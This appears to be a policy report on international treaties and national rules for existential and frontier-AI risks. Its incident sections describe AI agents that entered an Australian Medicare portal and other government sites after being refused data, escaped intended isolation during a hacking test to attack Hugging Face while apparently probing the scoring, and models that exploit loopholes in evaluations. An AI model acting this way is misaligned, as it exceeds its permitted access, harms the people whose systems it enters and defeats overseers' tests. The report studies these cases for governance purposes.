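| Amendments | Experts draft them, and a simple or two-thirds majority of parties makes them binding on all | Montreal Protocol |
| Courts | National "science courts", or an international court open to citizens, which must consider minority scientific opinions | European Court of Human Rights |
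| Public participation | Comment periods, observers at meetings and annual safety reports | Treaty on trade in endangered species |
| Scientists | Compulsory training and a code of conduct, whoever funds the work | American bar associations |
| Laboratories | International registration, inspections, minimum safety levels and fines | US registration of food facilities |
| Publications | Removal of details that could help an attacker | US advice on the H5N1 papers |

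Governments would also have to pay for significant damage if they failed to regulate their laboratories properly. This resembles Varian's remedy for the weakest link, but no state could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so liability would deter governments less than the harm warrants.

Wilson's amendment rule would let a majority impose rules for a whole new technology on states that voted against them. This goes well beyond the rule's model, the Montreal Protocol, which covers a new chemical only for states that ratify the change.

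### Which organisation could host it

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) considers which organisation could develop a treaty covering all emerging technologies. Most global treaties come from the United Nations General Assembly, but only a member state or certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The UN's Economic and Social Council consults more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations, but only a state can propose a text.

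Each specialised organisation covers part of the subject. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has experience with treaties on ozone and hazardous waste, but engineered viruses and AI seem to lie outside its mandate. WHO deals with viruses but not AI. At the time, it was short of money and had produced only one treaty, on tobacco. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, discusses the ethics of new technologies but usually prefers non-binding texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has scientific and economic expertise, but it then had only 34 members, all developed countries.

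Wilson and Baum think a new body might be best. It could begin by studying the technologies and later draft a treaty, as a conservation union of governments and private groups once did for trade in endangered species. A new body would solve the problem of mandates, but it would need funding. They also warn of treaty fatigue, because some poor countries lack the resources to administer more treaties and some rich ones do not want to spend more on them.

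### The draft Convention on Existential Risks

The Regulatory Institute wants a generic text because a new existential risk could emerge at any time, and treaties take many years to negotiate. It adds that a single convention could use the same mechanisms across sectors and cover combined risks that do not clearly fall under any existing treaty.

The Institute's founder, Manfred Kohler, described the duties he had in mind early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in an essay for The Regulatory Review. Kohler (2020), in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, calls a risk urgent if delay quickly makes it more expensive to reduce, or if it is about to become unmanageable. He proposes an agreement with four main parts:

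- A panel of experts or state representatives identifies urgent existential risks by a qualified majority.
- Each state must counter these risks on its own territory.
- A state that cannot do so alone must ask other members for help.
- If a state refuses to act, the others may take all necessary lawful action to compel it.

Kohler admits that the last two conflict with the current international order. He therefore also wants countries to add a sanction clause to their other agreements, on any subject, whenever they amend them. A country could then suspend its obligations under a trade agreement, for example, if its partner ignored a dangerous outbreak. One large economy could start this alone. The clause would work much like a market-access condition, but a government could misuse it against a rival unless an independent panel decided who had failed to act.

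If some members of an existing agreement refused the clause, Kohler would rescind the agreement and replace it with a new one among the rest. Doing this with the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents could end the duty to warn for the countries whose neighbours most need warnings.

The Institute suggests that states might give up more sovereignty for existential risks than for ordinary ones, but the chemical and biological weapons treaties are evidence against this. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that the organisation overseeing the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no inspections. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, yet states have accepted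 more intrusive oversight for chemical weapons. Their willingness to accept oversight seems to depend more on how easily inspectors can tell a weapon from legitimate work than on how many people it could kill. However, neither treaty directly tests the Institute's suggestion, because governments did not negotiate them as protection against human extinction.

The Institute also worries about places that no state effectively controls. Gene editing does not need large facilities, so someone could set up a laboratory on a ship registered in a weak state and work on the high seas. The flag state would be responsible for supervising the ship, but some oil tankers sail under false flags, which shows that this supervision can be ineffective.

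International law on the high seas has since developed somewhat. A treaty on marine biodiversity entered into force on 17 January 2026, and Ekwere (2026) argues in *Accountability Without Territory* that it gives states real responsibilities to supervise activities beyond their territory. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, has adopted articles on states' duty to prevent significant environmental harm on the high seas. The treaty and the articles are both about the environment, and neither sets up inspections of floating laboratories.

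### Defining a catastrophe in advance

A general treaty needs to define which dangers it covers. Wilson cites the view that an event killing 10,000 people would not be a global catastrophe, but one killing 10 million would. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. COVID-19, with almost 15 million excess deaths in two years, would count under the first definition but not the second. A convention limited to existential risks might not cover a laboratory that could start a pandemic of that size.

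A low threshold would make the treaty overlap with the International Health Regulations and other existing rules, while a high one would nearly always let a government argue that its own project fell short. The choice of threshold also depends on values. *Democratising Risk* calls on scholars of existential risk to acknowledge their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic. Wilson's plan partly does this by including civil society in the body of experts and requiring that body to consider public opinion.

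### Duties based on disputed probabilities

Wilson's own example shows how hard it would be to apply the precautionary principle. Before and after the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, opponents asked several courts to stop it, fearing that it might create a black hole. All of them failed, and an American appeals court found the alleged harm too speculative. Scientists at CERN, which runs the collider, wrote almost all the safety reports and found no danger. Wilson contrasts this with outside estimates of the risk of disaster. He reports that the astronomer Martin Rees put it at 1 in 50 million and the philosopher Toby Ord at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

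If a disaster would kill 8 billion people, the expected death toll by these figures ranges from 160 to 800,000. A regulator might approve the collider on the lowest estimate and ban it on the highest. Physicists had a strong reason to think it was safe, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years. But Wilson's courts would have to consider minority opinions even if nobody could test them, and for some activities the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable. That could have delayed or prevented the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

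Wilson distrusts scientists as judges of their own work because they want funding and discoveries. Sundaram (2023) replies that self-governance within research is central to how science develops, and that ignoring it would discard useful tools against existential risk. The H5N1 case gives each some support. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused the H5N1 experiments in January 2012, but they ended the pause themselves a year later, and journals published both studies in full.

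Preparing for unknown technologies could also justify extreme surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that a general ability to handle the most dangerous inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", a passage to which AIER, an American free-market institute, objects. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the system would have to exist before the invention did. Wilson's plan for registered laboratories and traceable DNA synthesisers is far milder, but it also raises the question of how much intrusion people should accept for a danger that may never appear.

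### One treaty for unlike dangers

Containment and DNA screening can reduce the risk from pathogens, but neither helps against software that anyone can copy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limits on computing power, which is possible because it covers only AI. No comparable measure works for a virus or a nanomaterial.

A general treaty could leave these details to separate annexes, but it would then be a framework convention, and states would still have much to negotiate. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a compromise for AI alone, combining a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. Even one technology may be too much for a single treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes rules to stop anyone from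 building superintelligent AI, but expects different treaties to cover different parts.

Some of Wilson's measures, including registration, staff training and incident reports, would suit several technologies. Others could reduce support for the treaty. He counts heritable changes to human genes as a catastrophic risk, partly because altered and unaltered people might go to war. Many countries disagree about the morality of such changes, and Anomaly raised this objection when Barrett proposed a worldwide ban on genetic enhancement. A government might reject good rules for virus laboratories because the same treaty restricted fertility medicine.

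### How much time would a general treaty save?

The best argument for a general treaty is that it would be ready when a new danger appeared. Suppose governments need three years to agree on institutions and voting rules, two to write technical rules for a new technology and three to ratify them, for a total of eight years. If a general treaty were already in force, they would need only two years if a majority could bind everyone, or five if each state still had to ratify the new rules. Half of the six-year saving therefore depends on majority voting, which is probably the part of the treaty governments would resist most.

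Earlier treaties suggest that preparation helps, but mostly when it addresses a specific danger. The IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents and the Vienna Convention on ozone both gave negotiators a head start, and each dealt with one that was already known. A generic draft would settle who votes and who inspects, but not what the inspectors should look for, and if no state had joined it, it would save negotiators only some of the writing.

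### The search for a sponsor

A treaty needs at least one government willing to propose it and spend years persuading others. The Regulatory Institute says it cannot lobby for its own draft and invites others to do so. Even a committed sponsor may fail, as Switzerland did with its nuclear amendment.

R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will restrict itself on AI while its adversaries push ahead. The European Leadership Network (2025) lists geopolitical competition first among five obstacles to reducing existential risks. Greminger (2026) was more hopeful at the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report, saying that a shared perception of a threat may be enough for even strategic rivals to cooperate. But the report he was praising proposes a compact only on extreme AI risks.

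Specialists with access to a government have also preferred smaller steps. For the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), researchers held workshops at Finland's foreign ministry and chose three opportunities from more than 100 proposals. The report recommends work on geoengineering research, planning for severe engineered pandemics, and building international support for reducing existential risk.

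The treaties that governments have concluded since 2013 are also narrower. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention is technology-neutral, so it need not name particular kinds of AI system. It exempts most private-sector activities, which Hoxtell expects to limit its effect.

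### What surveys of the rules have found

Rhodes and Kemp's survey, first prepared in 2019, supports Wilson's claim that international law has large gaps. They found that treaties covered nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately. Almost no international rules covered catastrophic uses of AI or solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They cite a 2017 survey in which only 15 of 45 projects aiming at highly capable AI were directly involved in safety research. The AI findings are now dated, but the weaknesses Rhodes and Kemp describe in the biological weapons regime remain.

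A general treaty could help where no rules exist, as with geoengineering. It would help less where rules exist but aren't enforced, as with biological weapons. Governments already have a treaty on those weapons but have refused inspections, and they could refuse them again under a new treaty.

The survey also shows that central coordination isn't always necessary. National space agencies and scientists do a reasonable job of finding dangerous asteroids and studying how to deflect them through a loose network linked to a UN committee. The network depends heavily on a few partners and does little to prepare for an impact, but its members share data openly and have few reasons to compete.

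Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The General Assembly could pass a resolution setting up an advisory panel to look for new dangers, and no parliament would have to ratify the resolution. The panel could warn governments early but could not make them act.

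## Frontier AI under differing national rules

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company that builds one must test it for serious dangers before selling it in the European Union. In Australia, the company can decide whether to test the model and whom to tell if something goes wrong. No treaty in force sets a minimum standard for both. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced models, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

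### What developers must do in different countries

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes the duties in more detail, and most leading Western developers have signed it, though Meta refused.

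California and New York set their training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserve most duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's rules but not theirs. Both states rely mainly on public disclosure. The developer writes and publishes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it if it doesn't follow the plan.

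Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found no US federal law that applied to large language models and agents. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe US rules as a mixture of sectoral rules, state initiatives and voluntary guidance. China's rules are binding but mostly concern what the public sees. A company must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment before launching a service that could influence public opinion.

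The table shows the position in December 2026. Australia stands for the many countries with no specific law.

| Jurisdiction | Testing before release | Independent evaluation | Models used only inside the company | Incident reports | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Required for models with systemic risk | The Commission can order one; the code expects outside evaluators in most cases | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the EU market | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
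| US, federal: no frontier AI law | Voluntary | Voluntary, by agreement with a federal testing centre | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific power |
| California: in force since January 2026 | Developer must publish and follow its own plan | Developer must disclose whether outsiders took part | Developer must report its risk assessments to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; fines up to $1 million |
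| New York: in force from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | None; fines up to $3 million |
| China: generative AI rules since August 2023 | Security assessment for many public services | Regulators can test the service | Exempt | Within hours for major cyber incidents, under general rules | Regulators can order a suspension |
| UK: no frontier AI law | Voluntary | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific power |
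| Australia: no specific law, bill planned for 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | No specific rule | Voluntary | No specific power |

Only the EU and China can take a model off the market under rules written for AI. Other governments could use computer crime laws or emergency powers, but during an incident they would first have to work out whether these apply.

The widest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. Developers try out their newest agents for weeks or months before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. California and New York cover the risks of such use, but the other jurisdictions barely address them.

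National rules protect some people abroad. Developers must comply with the AI Act to sell in the EU, wherever they are based. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, Australians benefit from the tests it ran for Europe. They get no such benefit from a model that the developer keeps to itself or never offers in Europe.

Binding rules are spreading. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, took effect in January 2026. But countries have passed laws faster than they have built the ability to carry them out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a Chinese-led writing group, looked for reasonably stable arrangements in 24 countries up to the end of August 2026.

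| Arrangement | Countries that have it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling what a deployed system may do | 5 |

ICAO's auditors found the same pattern in aviation. The AI figures are less reliable than ICAO's because they are judgments based on public information, not audits. They would not include any confidential arrangement between two governments' security agencies.

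### Five routes across a border

The most ordinary route is remote access, in which a customer abroad sends a request to a model on the developer's servers and gets an answer in seconds. With this route, the developer can still close the account if the customer misuses the model. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American developer, said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations worldwide and had broken into a few. The misuse is real, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. It is not known whether developers under lax rules suffer more of it, because companies do not publish comparable figures.

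Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, can reach a country where nobody has chosen to use them. Both began with OpenAI, which is based in California, a state with one of the few binding laws on frontier AI, so the incidents are poor evidence that danger comes mainly from the countries with the weakest rules.

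A third route is the copying or theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its developer. The best-documented cases are leaks. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Developers also accuse rivals of training on their models' answers, which copies some abilities without the weights. Theft by a foreign government is plausible, since the weights are valuable and fit on a few disks, but there is little public evidence of it. This route is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because if a developer keeps identical copies in five countries, a thief needs only the worst-guarded one.

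Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may have changed. By its maker's account, the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September 2026 on an index of capability by the firm Artificial Analysis, where the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months. If the lag is still around three months, a country that holds back a closed model for a year of tests keeps comparable abilities out of reach for only about three months. How much harm open models will do is uncertain, because it depends on what they can do by then and on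 how well others have prepared.

The evidence is weakest for companies relocating to escape safety rules. Faveri and colleagues want more consistent rules partly to prevent "regulatory venue shopping" by international firms, but they do not count how many firms have moved for this reason. Computing work can move abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, but they went for American chips they could not get in China, not for laxer safety rules. Companies have more often responded to strict rules by withholding a product. In 2024, for example, Meta excluded people in the EU from its licence for new image-reading models, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

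### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then got into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the data were aggregated and that the government believes the agent did not reach personal information. The portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents entered.

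Documents later tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out by date, show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not recorded the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news travels within the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

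OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It could have raised the matter on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, but Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, says the subject did not come up. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of it until 19 September.

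OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and gets an alert if one uses the internet in an unplanned way. Because of this, he said, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

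Hugging Face, a company based in New York with a large office in Paris, runs a website where developers around the world share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

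The attacker and the victim were both American companies, but the risk was international because so many people download files from Hugging Face. Someone who secretly altered a popular model there could reach users in dozens of countries within a day. This danger is hypothetical, and according to METR, the attack was not intended to do this.

Infobae reports that after the attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions at Australian sites. Anthropic ran the search voluntarily, and no common rule required other developers to do the same.

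### What a common duty would have changed

A reporting deadline would have shortened the second stage of the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, as in California, Australia would have known by 27 August, before Altman's meeting, which would have cut 14 of the 92 days. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have known by 15 August, which would have cut 26. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI could not report what it had not yet noticed. Only a duty to monitor agents while they run would have shortened that period.

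A common duty would also need a wider definition of an incident than current laws use. California's reporting rule mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so it probably fell outside the rule. Any report under that law would have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to warn a foreign government. It is also unclear whether the EU's reporting duty would have covered an internal agent.

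The nuclear treaty on early notification requires states to warn the countries at risk, a duty that is missing for AI. An AI version could require developers to tell the affected government, and require each government to name an office that can be reached at any hour. This could have prevented most of the nine-day delay in Canberra.

Faster reporting would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the company noticed it before OpenAI identified its source. A duty to test models before release could have made such an attack more likely, because this one happened during a safety test. Requiring more tests without a minimum standard for isolating them would give agents more chances to escape, a problem shared by research on dangerous pathogens.

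### Australia's answer

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This creates no new duty and sets no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* goes further than the review, saying Australia will make companies report immediately when a model goes rogue. For now, companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which adds that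 OpenAI and Anthropic would both welcome a legal duty.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further than the review and announced a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three requirements for frontier companies: independent evaluation of their models, security controls throughout development and use, and rapid notice of incidents. The government is also considering duties to manage serious risks and publish safety plans. It may also make it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Parliament would deal with the legislation in 2027.

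The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules would apply to companies operating in Australia. OpenAI sells there, so it has a reason to comply. A group with no Australian customers that ran agents on an open model from another country would have little to lose by ignoring the regulator.

### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, which drew up the binding AI convention, is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems remain consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. They must also assess and reduce risks, give people remedies when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Stoyanova (2026), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes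 the treaty's scope to the organisation in which governments negotiated it. A human-rights body was a more natural place to address unfair decisions by officials than to set safety tests for frontier models.

The exemptions matter a great deal for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It generally leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could affect human rights. Governments must follow the convention in their own use of AI, but each can choose how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate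 measures".

By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three were still needed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more parties had ratified it the next day, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

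Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) presents the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because signing gives a government a reputation for supporting human rights, and the loose wording means the government need not change its laws at once. Signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Slow parliaments are a simpler explanation, and two years is not unusual for a treaty. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties could interpret its broad terms and monitor how states apply them, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

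### Does international law already oblige states to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. They note that experts disagree about the probability of human extinction from AI but generally accept that it is above zero. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and argue that the right to life obliges states to take active measures against such a threat. They conclude that a government that leaves AI unregulated is already in breach of its duty.

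*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* divides the danger into problems of control (whether people could stop a powerful system) and alignment (whether the system behaves as people intend). If people solved only the control problem, they could still correct a system that misbehaved. The worst case is an uncontrollable system with harmful aims. According to the article, a system improving itself might run into diminishing returns, but a runaway process is too serious to rule out.

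The legal steps are more open to dispute than the claim that the risk is above zero. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, and lawyers still disagree. The right to life binds states through human rights treaties, but China has never ratified the main global one. The United States has ratified it but does not accept that the treaty generally gives it duties towards people abroad. The two countries with the strongest AI industries could therefore both deny the obligation, and no court has general power to rule on the matter without their consent.

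A national court might be more receptive. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level. The judges had a wide scientific consensus on the danger and an internationally recognised range of cuts to choose from. A court hearing a similar case about AI would have no agreed probability of harm and no agreed measure to order. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, their argument establishes a duty to act but not the specific measures that a common standard must contain.

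### Technical standards and joint testing

Technical standards could supply some of that content. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how a company organises its management of AI, and auditors can certify that the company meets them. The European standards bodies are writing standards to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring or medical devices. The work fell behind schedule, and the EU has postponed the duties for those uses until at least December 2027. For frontier models, the voluntary code of practice takes the place of a formal standard.

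Wasi and colleagues identify a basic weakness in standards of this type. ISO 27001, the widely used information security standard, governs a company's processes, but an AI standard must also cover what the product does, because a well-run company can still release a model that behaves unpredictably in a new situation. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation.

One proposed solution to differing national rules is an AI label in a common format that software in any country can read. The US government required its suppliers to provide a similar label listing the components of a computer program, and the label then spread without a treaty. This is a practical way to spread a standard, but the proposed AI label covers bias, energy use and the origin of data, so a regulator would learn little from it about the risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons.

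Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 standards that relate to AI, and say that firms do not know which to follow. Google's charitable arm funded their work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but small companies, which have fewer lawyers, have the same complaint.

Government testers have begun to work out common methods. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has held joint tests of AI agents, and in February 2026 it published points of agreement on automated testing, according to the World Internet Conference. Joint tests can show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model, which governments would need to know before accepting each other's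 evaluations. But the network can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. A flaw in a shared test affects everyone who uses it, so the network's members have reason to agree on how to report results while continuing to try different tests.

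## Proposals for common AI safety rules

Since 2023, researchers have drafted agreements that would give an international body authority over frontier AI, which the network of government testers lacks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these drafts and proposes another. Governments have adopted none of them, but they called for some of the same measures in several declarations between September and November 2026.

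### Computing power as a trigger

A treaty on frontier AI has to define which models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Most drafts define them by the number of calculations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Governments can also monitor computation, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make.

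Most of the drafts set lower compute thresholds than current laws. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 proposal for a global compute cap uses a threshold of 10²¹ operations. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a draft by Tolga Bilge uses 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses 10²⁴.

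The table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach each threshold if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training computation | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil: ban | 2 days |
| 10²³ | Bilge: only a joint international laboratory may continue | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues: oversight; *Tentative Draft*: ban | 5 years |
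| 10²⁵ | EU law: testing and reporting; PauseAI: pause | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: duties for large developers | 500 years |

A university department with 16 chips could exceed Miotti and Wasil's limit in a weekend, so enforcing it would mean monitoring thousands of small laboratories and firms. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres.

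Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. The link between computation and ability is only an observed pattern, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would by then allow a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ today. Developers can also improve a model after its main training.

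The kind of model matters too. A small model trained on genetic sequences might help a bioweapons maker more than a large chatbot would. President Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore set a reporting threshold for such models a thousand times lower than the general one.

The alternatives also have problems. The number of parameters in a model rises with training computation but is harder for outsiders to monitor. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend using computation only as an initial filter and revising the threshold as often as every couple of months. A crude filter does little harm when it is used only to select models for testing, but more when it is used to ban models from being built.

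### A framework convention with protocols

In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for a framework convention on AI. It sorts AI development by level of risk instead of computing power. Only an international joint laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed.

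As in any framework convention, later protocols would set most duties, so at first members would have little to verify beyond whether each state attended meetings and submitted its reports. CIGI's risk levels would be much harder to apply, because experts would have to estimate the danger of a model that does not exist yet and convince a government to stop its own companies based on that estimate. The convention would not bind states that did not join, and members could still refuse any protocol they disliked.

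The main objection to starting with a framework convention and adding binding rules later is that it takes too long. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005. Frontier models have changed greatly in much less time. Defenders can point to the ozone treaties, whose first binding limits were adopted only two years after the framework. Villalobos and Maas's compromise would also save time by setting specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. These might include a duty to report serious incidents.

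This argument is more convincing if states could agree quickly on what to limit. The ozone negotiators had a short list of measurable chemicals, but AI negotiators would still disagree about what to measure after agreeing on the aim.

### Certification of whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify governments, not companies or models. States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI developers. The organisation would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and was enforcing them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The design borrows from international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. It does not cover military AI.

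The organisation's auditors would need to measure how well a regulator works. ICAO's audits show that outsiders can do this roughly, though states find it easier to improve their laws than their enforcement. Customs officers would also need to know where the AI behind a product came from. This would be easy for a chatbot sold by subscription, but they could not tell by looking at a car part whether an engineer had designed it with an uncertified model.

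The penalty is also much harder to use against a large country than a small one. The United States could downgrade Thailand's aviation regulator with almost no harm to itself. Few governments could block American AI services that their hospitals, banks and ministries use every day. A country that lost sales might also challenge the import ban under world trade law, which allows exceptions for health and national security, though countries can dispute whether they apply.

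Supporters can reply that the large countries have their own reasons to join. The United States and China would each like the other's developers to be supervised, and certification would leave that supervision to national officials, so no foreign inspector would need to enter a company's laboratory. Both countries might therefore join voluntarily, but this does not help the other members if one of them refuses.

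### A pause that depends on test results

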